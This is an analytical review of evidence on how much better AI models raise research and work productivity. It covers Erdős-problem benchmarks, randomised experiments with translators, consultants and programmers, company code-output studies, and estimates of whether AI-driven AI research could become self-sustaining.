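Astra seems able to solve two problems that the other four models failed to solve. Two successes in 68 attempts would normally be too few to establish a difference between models. Even if Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were equally good, there would be a one in four chance that both successes were Astra's. But Adamczewski and Bloom repeated the attempts, and Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, each time for less than $300.

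With larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra solved three more. In total, it succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on these five problems and failed in all 172 attempts on 56 others. If every problem were equally hard, we would expect the 14 successes to be spread over about 13 problems instead of five. This supports the idea of a limited reach, although the limit is not sharp, since Astra solved two of the five problems in only one of three attempts each.

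Returns on further spending fell quickly. The original test cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, so the three additional solutions cost more than $60,000 each. Part of this money went to repeating problems Astra had already solved, but most of it went to failed attempts.

The test may understate the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and fail to write it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) mentions an earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem that took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. The Lean version was so long mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. Astra's advantage could therefore come partly from being better at writing proofs in Lean.

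The limit soon moved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from one OpenAI release on 6 October. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts and later withdrew three. The manuscripts form 372 groups, so the model produced something worth publishing on very roughly one problem in eleven.

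The apple-picking model predicts this when a better agent arrives at a problem list that the previous one has largely exhausted. But the release doesn't show how much of the gain came from ability. OpenAI said each result took about three hours of computation on average, but Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* notes that the company did not publish the computing time for individual problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people should treat the claim that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt is about how OpenAI obtained the results, and Lean can still confirm the proofs written in it.

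### When discoveries create new easy improvements

In the apple-picking model, the number of improvements is fixed. Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real discoveries also create new improvements, including some that agents can find. For example, a new way to connect a model's layers brings new settings to adjust, and agents are good at adjusting settings. In November 2024, a speedrun contestant saved 8 percent by borrowing such a design from computer vision, and later record-setters kept building on it. Stockfish's efficiency likewise jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks.

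METR's data on human contestants support this objection. While the training time fell from three minutes to a minute and a half, the human work needed for each further 1 percent stayed about the same. In Erdil and colleagues' equation, this means *b* was close to zero and improvements were not getting harder. The two contestants said that good ideas were becoming scarcer, but that their tools and intuition had improved enough to compensate.

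That evidence is weak, because it comes mostly from an AI model's estimates of human effort, and METR doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. Costs had also risen sharply before then. Up to the end of 2024, when contestants were mainly borrowing known techniques, a 1 percent improvement cost about $200. Once they had to invent their own, it cost more than ten times as much. The early improvements were cheap because other researchers had already developed the techniques, so how many easy improvements a project has may depend on research outside it.

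If discoveries keep making new improvements possible, the benefit of a better agent lasts longer but looks smaller. Suppose each human breakthrough makes ten smaller improvements possible, and agents search until they have found all the ones they can. The old agent finds six of the ten and the new one finds seven. The gain is only 17 percent, the same as in an area no agent has searched before, but it recurs with every breakthrough. The sevenfold gain occurs only where the old agent has already found nearly everything it can and no new improvements have appeared.

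In another version of the model, agents work on AI itself, and the improvements that one generation finds make the next more capable. Cunningham and Shetty show that this can continue without people only if there are enough improvements just beyond what the current agents can find. They present this as a proof of concept, not a forecast.

The speedrun and the Erdős list have fixed goals, so they make easy improvements seem to run out more completely than they would in a laboratory. A laboratory can move its agents to another part of its software, or to a question that nobody has asked. Somebody has to find that question first, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test doesn't measure this ability, although finding the right question is often the harder part of mathematical research.

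## What happens to output when people are given better models?

The most direct way to measure how much a better model adds is to give people models of different quality and compare their work. Few researchers have done this. Most compare people who use AI with people who don't, which measures the uplift from using AI but not how much more the next model would add.

### Translators with thirteen different models

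In a preregistered experiment reported in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) randomly assigned 300 professional translators to work alone or with one of 13 language models that differed in training compute. Each translator did one task without AI and then five more, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They translated short English texts into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, and earned a bonus for each text that three experienced translators graded highly.

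Translators without AI took ten minutes per text, and those with AI took just under seven. Among those with AI, a model with ten times the training compute cut the time per text by 12.3 percent, so translators could finish 14 percent more texts an hour. Grades also rose by 0.25 points on a seven-point scale.

The elasticity of speed with respect to training compute is therefore about 0.06. It would be higher if measured against most scales of ability instead, because developers have to multiply training compute many times to get a moderately better model.

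Less skilled translators gained more. Those who had taken longer than the median on the first task saved 21.1 percent of their time for each tenfold increase in compute, while faster translators saved 4.9 percent. If research is similar, experts may gain less from a better model than the average figure suggests.

### A year of model progress

Merali (2025) recruited more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers for a second experiment, reported in a separate paper, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. They worked alone or with one of 13 models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-5. Their tasks, such as analysing test data or evaluating a supplier's contract, took about 26 minutes on average. Each task paid $15, or $30 if an expert rated the result at least 5 out of 7.

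Workers given a model released a year later took about 8 percent less time per task, saving about two minutes on a 25-minute task, so they could do about 9 percent more tasks an hour. Having any AI at all raised base pay per minute by 81 percent, as much as seven years of model progress would at that rate.

If models gain 14 ECI points a year, as they have recently, each point made these workers about 0.6 percent faster. If models gained only half as many points a year when developers released the older ones, each point made the workers about 1.2 percent faster. Both figures are far below the very rough 9 percent per point that Cunningham and colleagues estimate for AI research. Their estimate measures something different, because it is for laboratories that let agents write code and run experiments, while these office workers asked a chatbot for help.

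The 8 percent figure is uncertain. Its p-value is about 0.04, so if newer models made no difference, a result at least this strong would arise by chance about one time in 25. In May 2025, Merali registered a plan for what appears to be the same experiment, with 250 professionals in five occupations and 16 models. The main variable in the plan was training compute, not release date. In the results, task time fell by about 6 percent with a tenfold increase in compute, but the p-value was 0.31, so this is weak evidence of any effect.

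Merali also treated workers without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. If the 8 percent estimate includes these workers, it combines the benefit of better AI with the benefit of having AI at all. Random assignment makes the groups of workers comparable, but the models differ in more than ability. For example, a newer model may take longer to answer, which would hide part of the benefit of its greater ability.

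Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly gain to more training compute and the rest to better algorithms. This split is doubtful because newer models tend to have both, so an estimate of the effect of compute alone will include some of the improvement that came from algorithms.

### When better answers don't lead to better work

The benefit of newer models also depended on the kind of task. For tasks that were mainly analysis and writing, a year of progress cut the time by 10.7 percent. For tasks that required several steps in other software, such as building a project chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, the estimated reduction was 4.8 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The models had little access to tools, so people had to do most of these steps themselves. Current agents can do many such steps on their own, so the gap may now be smaller.

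Better models made people faster but didn't improve the quality of their work. Merali had experts grade the models' own answers to the analysis and writing tasks. Each tenfold increase in training compute raised the grade by about half a point, and the best models scored above 6 out of 7. People working alone averaged 3.5. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used, which was better than the weaker models' own answers but worse than the best models' answers.

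The experiment doesn't show why. People may have asked the model for help with parts of the task instead of the whole, or rewritten good answers to suit their own judgement. With roughly 40 people per model, the experiment could also have missed a moderate improvement in quality. But if the pattern is real, a laboratory that switched to a much better model could see little improvement in its results until its researchers learned when to use the model's work unchanged.

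Neither experiment resembles a research project. The tasks took between ten minutes and an hour, came with clear instructions and had a result that an expert could grade soon afterwards. Tasks this short give a lower error rate little chance to make longer projects possible, which biases the estimates downward for research. They also don't require people to wait for experiments, which biases the estimates upward.

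### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR's trials compare AI with no AI, but METR ran one in early 2025 and another later that year, so together they give a rough idea of what newer tools added. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The first trial had 16 developers and the second had 57, ten of whom had been in the first. METR (2026) reports the following changes in how long tasks took when developers could use AI.

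| Trial | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Taken at face value, the results from the first trial and the returning developers imply that AI-assisted work became about 1.45 times as fast in roughly half a year. If the two estimates are independent, the uncertainty from chance alone runs from about 1.05 to 2 times as fast. The developers also switched to different kinds of tools and gained experience, so better models may account for only part of the change. The ten developers who returned may also differ from the six who didn't.

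METR considers the second trial very weak evidence about the size of the speed-up, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI cuts 80 of those hours by 5 percent, to 76, and the other 20 to 2. The work then takes 78 hours, a saving of 22 percent. If the developer submits only the first 80 hours of work to the trial, the measured saving is 5 percent.

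Some developers also failed to finish tasks that METR had told them to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran agents in the background while doing something else, which made it hard to measure how long their tasks took. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged more people from working without AI. METR considers the measured speed-up a likely lower bound.

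A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), tries to correct for the missing tasks and developers. It puts METR's overall estimate at a 6 percent speed-up, and raises this to about 20 percent under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. The missing tasks could therefore matter a good deal, but even under these assumptions the speed-up is far from a doubling.

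### Doing things faster or doing more valuable things

Surveys can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but respondents have to guess what they would have achieved without it. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had saved them roughly a fifth of their time when it had slowed them down, an overestimate of about 40 percentage points.

METR's survey, run between February and April 2026, had 349 respondents, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. METR asked them how much faster AI made their work and, in three different ways, how much more valuable AI made it. The median answer for speed was 3 times, and the medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times.

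These answers can differ because people use AI for work they would otherwise not have done. Suppose AI cuts the time a researcher needs for a week's usual work from 40 hours to 32. The researcher spends the other eight hours making interactive charts, which would take 80 hours without AI but are worth only as much as four hours of usual work done without AI. Doing everything without AI would take 120 hours, so the researcher is three times as fast, but the week's work is only 10 percent more valuable. METR suspects that Anthropic's employees think of speed this way when the company surveys them, and so overestimate their productivity.

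The answers about value may also be too high. METR looked more closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could examine, and METR is confident that both overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually keen on AI.

The median respondent also said they would give up 29 percent of their salary to keep their AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers get most of the benefit of their employees' extra work.

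Respondents estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, which implies that a year of better tools made it about 1.5 times as valuable. But they gave both estimates in 2026, when they knew that AI had improved a lot, so those who were unsure how useful it had been a year earlier may have chosen a lower number for 2025.

### A company that doubled its code changes

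*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company using its records, which don't depend on anyone's memory. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their productivity within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a programmer proposes to add to a project. The records cover 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

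The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. He et al. don't attribute the whole increase to AI. When they compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI, and removed changes that affected the whole company in the same month, they found that output rose to 1.46 times its earlier level. Two other methods, which compare developers only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, gave estimates of 1.14 and 1.18 times, and the 1.18 estimate was not statistically significant.

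The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the number of pull requests that added features rose somewhat faster than the total, so developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that developers merged into the main code fell from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid earlier changes stayed about the same, which suggests that quality didn't collapse.

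These are crude signs of quality. Reviewers were checking less thoroughly by the end, so a merge was weaker evidence of good code than before. Pull requests that fixed bugs also rose even faster than those that added features. The company may have been fixing old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced, and He and colleagues couldn't tell which. None of their checks measures what the extra code was worth to customers.

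The increase also required more money and working time. The company spent $42 per developer on the AI tool Claude Code in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. Spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. If AI made developers 1.46 times as productive, each additional pull request in April 2026 cost roughly $60 in AI use, which is small next to a programmer's wages. Developers also worked about one more day a month, which accounts for at most a fifth of the gain.

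The study can't show how much of the gain came from better models, even though Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 during it. Developers were using AI more every month, so output would have risen after each release even if the new model hadn't helped. When He and colleagues tested a made-up release in August 2025, a month with no new model, they found an effect as large as those for the real releases.

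The gain depended more on the age of the code than on the developer's seniority. AI adoption raised the number of pull requests by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older ones, the increase was 12 percent and could have been due to chance. Junior and senior engineers gained about equally, unlike Merali's translators. He and colleagues report that *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) found that experienced programmers got most of the benefit. So the larger gains for less skilled translators may not carry over to harder work.

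He and colleagues consider their estimates an upper bound for the software industry, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, had many new projects and put no limit on AI spending. An AI laboratory has all these advantages too, but it also has to run experiments, which AI speeds up less than it does coding.

### From code to software that people use

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares three generations of AI tools, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. The first generation, from 2022, completes code as the programmer types. The second is agents that edit code while the programmer watches, and the third is agents that work alone and submit a pull request.

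The study matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier. It used the earlier year because many people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows output after a developer had adopted all three generations, as a multiple of output without AI.

| Stage of production | Output with all three generations |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
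| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of related changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 times |

AI appears to have made these developers 17 times as productive if output is measured in lines of code, 2.8 times as productive if it is measured in commits, and 1.3 times as productive if it is measured in releases.

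Comparing generations comes closer to showing what better AI adds. Autocomplete alone raised the number of lines of code to 3.3 times its original level and the number of releases by 10 percent. All three generations together produced about five times as many lines as autocomplete alone but only about 18 percent more releases, which is an elasticity of releases with respect to code of about 0.1. However, the generations differ in more than model quality, and different people adopted them in different years.

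Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a chain of production functions, one for each stage, in the same CES form as the one for labour and experimental compute. Each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing and integrating code. If the output of one stage is multiplied by *A* and human effort stays fixed, the output of the next stage is multiplied by

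[*θA*^ρ + (1 − *θ*)]^(1/ρ).

Here *θ* is the percentage by which the next stage's output initially rises when the earlier stage's output rises by 1 percent. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort at 0.25, so *ρ* is −3. If *θ* is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises the next stage's output by 21 percent. Ten times as much code raises it by 26 percent, which is about the most that more code alone can achieve.

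A tool that works at a later stage loses less of its benefit before release. For example, agents that produce whole pull requests are only two stages away from a release, while autocomplete is five stages away. Modestly improving how well AI prepares software for release could therefore be worth more than greatly improving how fast it writes code. The losses may be smaller than the model predicts, because it keeps the effort at each stage fixed, whereas developers who write code faster can spend more time on review and release.

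Demirer and colleagues average the percentage gains of individual developers, which may also exaggerate the contrast between 180 and 30 percent. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55 percent, but the total rises by only 11 percent. Less active developers did gain more, so total coding activity probably rose by less than 180 percent.

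The second is that the figure for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted AI. These developers are a minority, and they may be more experienced than the others and gain less from AI at every stage, so part of the drop between commits and releases may come from measuring different people. A release might also contain more improvements than it used to, which a count of releases would miss.

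Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. Since mid-2025, the number of new applications has risen in Apple's and Google's app stores and the Chrome browser's extension store, but barely changed on the download site SourceForge. On all four, total use of new applications in their first three months didn't increase, and a larger share of them had almost no users.

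The additional applications may still have value despite this result. People have limited time and may take longer than three months to discover a good one, and the data exclude software that companies write for their own use. But more applications add little if people have no more time to try them, just as more drafts of research add little if nobody has time to read them.

### Counting papers

Paper counts have the same weakness as counts of code, because AI makes papers easier to write whether or not they report a good result. Suppose a research group goes from 10 papers a year to 14, while the share that contain a useful result falls from 50 to 40 percent. The group publishes 40 percent more papers but produces only 12 percent more useful results. The share of useful papers could have fallen in the same way during the 2026 rise in mathematics preprints.

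Something similar seems to have happened with books. Demirer and colleagues cite research finding that language models tripled the number of new books on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality declined. The quality of scientific papers is harder to measure quickly. Citations take years to accumulate, and they depend on how many people work on a topic as well as on how good the paper is. To measure research output, researchers would have to ask experts to judge a sample of papers without telling them which ones involved AI.

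### What short trials miss

Counts of code and papers tend to overstate the gain, but short experiments may understate it because people need time to learn a new tool. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers' pull requests rose by about 12 percent when they first used AI. In the month-by-month estimates, output was 1.5 times its earlier level after three months and 2 times after nine. A trial lasting a few weeks would have measured little more than the initial 12 percent.

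However, part of this growth may come from the way He and colleagues measured it. Developers who have more to do also use AI more, so heavy use may be a result of high output as well as a cause. He and colleagues cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers that has the same problem. It found about 40 percent more pull requests in the weeks when engineers used AI most, but those may have been busy weeks anyway.

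Organisations also need time to adjust. The economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in Fortune that getting productivity gains from any technology takes organisational changes, additional investment and training. Merali's participants had one practice attempt with their model and did tasks designed for them. They couldn't reorganise their work around the model, choose more ambitious tasks or hand over a whole project.

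Researchers' habits can distort comparisons between models. A researcher who switches to a better model may keep checking every line of its code out of habit, even if the model is reliable enough to work alone. The new model then seems to add little until the researcher changes how they work. If an even better model arrives before that happens, people may credit it with a gain that the previous model made possible.

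### A trial on whole research projects

An experiment could directly measure how a better model affects research output by randomly assigning researchers to models of different capability for a whole project. The researchers would all have the same working hours, AI budget and computing power for experiments. At the end, experts who didn't know which model each group had used would judge how many results were correct and how useful they were.

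Such a trial would avoid several problems of the existing studies. Everyone would have AI, so fewer people would refuse to take part than in METR's trials. Judging the results would prevent extra drafts and code from counting as output. Assigning the models at random would let the researchers separate the effect of the model from that of growing experience with AI, which He and colleagues could not do. Assigning whole teams would be best, since colleagues who shared code would also share the benefit of the better model.

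A laboratory could measure how a new model affects output with little extra work, by giving the model to a random half of its teams a few months before the others. He et al. recommend this kind of gradual introduction to separate the effect of a model from the effect of accumulated use. However, a few months may be too short for whole projects, and a laboratory racing competitors may not want to withhold its best model from half its staff.

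The main difficulty is that output varies so much between researchers. Suppose a researcher one standard deviation above the median produces 1.65 times as much as the median researcher. The trial would then need about 1,650 researchers using each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5 percent gain at the usual significance level, and about 24 using each model to have the same chance of detecting a 50 percent gain. The number falls if researchers' earlier output predicts their later output well, or if each researcher completes one project with each model, which takes twice as long.

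Almost no laboratory could therefore directly test two models released six weeks apart. Testing many models over a wide range of ability, as Merali did, is more practical, and Merali plans to do the same with tasks in machine-learning research and scientific discovery that take several days. Researchers would then have to estimate the effect of a small improvement from a curve fitted to the results. That works if output rises smoothly with ability, but the curve would blur any sudden jump, such as when a model becomes reliable enough to take over a whole task.

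## How large is the effect in AI research today?

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues studied how much improvements in AI speed up further AI research, and whether the effect is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. They estimate that each additional point on the ECI makes AI research about 9 percent more productive, and that self-sustaining acceleration would require about 15 percent per point. Both figures depend on a few poorly known quantities.

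### Three terms that must multiply to more than one

Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less training compute to reach the same capability. More efficient algorithms make the next model more capable, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort makes the algorithms more efficient still. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

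All three terms are elasticities. The return to research is the percentage by which efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 percent, given that improvements get harder to find.

Suppose the product is 0.6. A 10 percent improvement in algorithms then produces a better model, which leads to a further 6 percent improvement, then 3.6 percent, and so on. Each gain is smaller than the last, and together they add up to about 25 percent. If the product is 1.2, the same 10 percent improvement leads to a further 12 percent, then 14.4 percent, and the gains keep growing.

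Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research staff and experimental compute also triple, which gives a return of 1.

The estimate of how capability responds to efficiency assumes that doubling an algorithm's efficiency helps as much as doubling training compute. Comparing models' ECI scores with their training compute gives a coefficient of about 6.5, so a 1 percent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points, and doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

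With these values, the remaining term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point gain on the ECI would have to increase research effort by about 15 percent. Cunningham and colleagues use the switch from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 as an example of a one-point gain. On Epoch AI's scores, the gain is 1.8 points, so the new model would have to increase research effort at the laboratory of fifty researchers by nearly 30 percent. That is equivalent to hiring 14 more researchers and giving them their share of chips and AI.

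### How firm is the 15 percent threshold?

The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and Cunningham and colleagues list widely varying estimates of that rate. The table shows what some of these estimates would imply if research effort triples each year. The last column replaces 6.5 with the value that would reproduce the ECI's recent rise of 14 to 15 points a year, assuming training compute grows about 4.5-fold a year.

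| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per ECI point, using 6.5 | Threshold per ECI point, fitted to the ECI trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% | 20% |
| 3 times | 1 | 15% | 18% |
| 3.5 times | 1.14 | 13% | 17% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% | 13% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the threshold using 6.5 is only 7 percent. That is below the 9 percent estimate, so acceleration would already be sustaining itself. But tenfold growth and 6.5 together imply that the ECI rises by about 25 points a year, far more than it does. In the last column, the threshold stays above 9 percent in every row. This check is rough too, because companies have published little about their training compute since 2024.

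The value of 6.5 may also be too high. Newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so in a comparison across models, some of the gains attributed to compute may have come from algorithms. A lower value would raise the threshold.

### Where the 9 percent comes from

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its programming agent, Claude Code. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In spring 2026, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. At 15 percent per point, the rise would have been more than ninefold.

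Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain would give only 4.4 percent per point. METR's survey of technical workers implies an even lower figure. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, a rise of about 3 percent per point if models gained 14 points in that time. They expected the multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027, which is less than 2 percent per point at the same rate of progress, so they did not expect the effect of each point to grow. But most respondents don't work at leading AI laboratories, where staff can use the newest models first.

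It is also unclear what the fourfold figure measures, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticises Anthropic for publishing it without making this clear. If staff were thinking of speed, as METR suspects, the gain in useful research might be much smaller.

The calculation also combines figures for two models. The survey was about Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system card for a later model, Mythos 5, reports Mythos Preview well ahead of Opus 4.8 on tests such as developing software exploits. If Mythos Preview were 4 points ahead on the ECI, the fourfold gain would have taken 20 points, and the estimate would fall to 7 percent.

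An average over 16 points could also be far below the current response, because AI may have added little to research for most of that period and a great deal at the end. If the whole fourfold gain came in the last six points, the gain would be 26 percent per point, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise over time. They note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

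Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold gain in autumn 2026. If they were using models about as capable as Claude Fable 5.1, which scores about 22 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that would be a gain of 12 percent per point. Such polls are weak evidence, and the staff may have been using better models than Anthropic had released, which would lower the figure.

### What eightfold code output implies

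Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, bases his estimate on code output rather than on what staff believe about their own productivity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in merged code. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps only with coding. If research output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of one half, output per person rises by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

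This result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If code is a poor substitute (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), researchers spend less time coding as AI speeds it up, and more time on other work. AI must then have made coding 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times as much code, and their output rises to 2.7 times its earlier level. If code is a good substitute (an elasticity of 2), researchers move most of their time into coding. AI need only have made coding about five times as fast for them to produce that much code, and their output rises to 2.9 times its earlier level.

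If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most have doubled, even if coding took no time. The eightfold increase is therefore evidence against fixed proportions, provided researchers spend their time sensibly. Kwa concedes that they may write more code partly because it has become fun.

AI may also use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial with programmers, the code for a typical task was 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Using a middle value and assuming that AI helps less with important code, Kwa gets a gain of 1.8 to 2.1 times. His overall estimate is about 2.5 times, which would be 6 percent per point over the same 16 points. He says some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

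### From staff productivity to AI progress

AI research also needs computing power, so making researchers more productive speeds it up by a smaller factor. Kwa cites Greenblatt, who suggests that research speed is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. Under this formula, a fourfold gain in labour with compute unchanged makes research 2.1 times as fast. The table applies this adjustment to the estimates above.

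| Gain in staff productivity | Per ECI point, before the adjustment | Per ECI point, after the adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times over 16 points | 4.4% | 2.4% |
| 2.5 times over 16 points | 6% | 3% |
| 4 times over 16 points | 9% | 5% |
| 12 times over 22 points | 12% | 6% |
| 4 times over the last 6 points | 26% | 14% |

After the adjustment, the result is just below the 15 percent threshold even if the whole gain came in the last six points. So the survey would support self-sustaining acceleration only if the recent response was very steep and labour made up most of research effort, or if the threshold is actually lower.

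Anthropic thinks even less of the gain reaches overall progress. It monitors whether AI has caused a sustained doubling in the overall pace of its AI progress. In the Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026, Anthropic estimates that the fourfold gain in productivity made progress less than twice as fast. Doubling the pace this way would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large, or about fortyfold. By Greenblatt's formula, a 3.5-fold gain would be enough.

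Anthropic has not published the calculation behind this estimate. If progress is proportional to staff productivity raised to a constant power, that power would have to be about 0.19 for a fortyfold productivity gain to double progress. A fourfold gain would then make progress 1.3 times as fast. The estimate also fits a model in which labour and experimental compute have equal weights and are poor substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In that model, a fourfold gain makes progress 1.6 times as fast and a fortyfold gain makes it 1.95 times as fast, close to the ceiling of 2.

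Anthropic also followed up early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than or different from what staff had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Staff initially gave the model too much credit here, so they may have done the same in the survey.

### A second estimate, from research spending

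Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to estimate the response, without surveys. They treat AI labour as the number of copies a laboratory can run multiplied by a measure of their quality. The quality exponent, *γ*, is the percentage increase in the number of copies that would be worth as much as a 1 percent gain in capability. They put *γ* between 0.15 and 0.3, which makes a one-point gain on the ECI worth about 16 to 35 percent more copies.

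If a laboratory divides its budget efficiently, a 1 percent increase in AI labour raises research effort by AI labour's share of research spending. The response to capability is then

*γ* × share of research spending that goes to running AI.

If a laboratory spends 10 percent of its research budget on running AI, a one-point gain adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to its research effort. To reach 0.15, it would have to spend about half its budget on running AI if *γ* is 0.3, or essentially all of it if *γ* is 0.15.

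The two methods don't agree well. For this one to give 9 percent per point, laboratories would already have to be spending between 29 and 58 percent of their research budgets on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues think they still spend little on it compared with staff and experiments. The staff may have overestimated their gains, or the estimate of *γ* may be too low. Cunningham and colleagues derived the range for *γ* from a 2023 report on the trade-off between training and inference compute, combining results for different tasks and generations of models. The report predates coding agents.

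No laboratory has published what share of its spending goes to running AI for research. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton and researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft want governments to require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending. Such figures would narrow this estimate more than another survey of staff would.

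### Is the response getting stronger?

OpenAI says that the share of its research compute used for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the response is rising fast, because in the spending calculation it grows in proportion to AI's share of the budget. But the share cannot have started above 1 percent. If it started at 0.1 percent, it is now 10 percent, and the response is still no more than about 3 percent per point. From there, the share, and the response with it, could grow at most another tenfold.

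Using so much more AI also adds to research effort, which raises the threshold unless algorithms improve faster. If AI makes up 10 percent of research spending and its use grows 100-fold in a year, research effort grows about 4.3-fold instead of threefold. If algorithmic efficiency still only triples, the return to research falls from 1 to 0.76, and the threshold rises from 15 to about 20 percent.

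AI also appears to be getting better at judgement, a weakness that has limited its contribution to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Claude models and human researchers chose what to do next in a research project. Models released in 2025 beat the human choice 50 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time.

Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the feedback would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself, compared with only about 1.7 times by Cunningham and colleagues' numbers. If the threshold is 15 percent, Naam's estimate corresponds to a response of 1.5 to 3 percent per point, the same as in the spending calculation with a 10 percent share. He argues that OpenAI's data show AI can automate only short pieces of research work, and that progress shows no sign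 of speeding up.

Whether progress has sped up depends on the index. The public ECI has risen steadily since 2024. Anthropic's own version, which includes unpublished tests, rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast in the period before Mythos Preview as it had earlier. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the improvements it could identify and concluded that AI had contributed little to those improvements. In June, it judged that the next generation of models was on the expected trend in its ability to do AI research, and well below Anthropic's engineers. In September, it still found no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI.

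METR's later investigation of Anthropic found a larger role for AI. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration in late 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, as quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic then acknowledged its progress could be twice as fast as in 2024–2025. He concludes that the company has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement.

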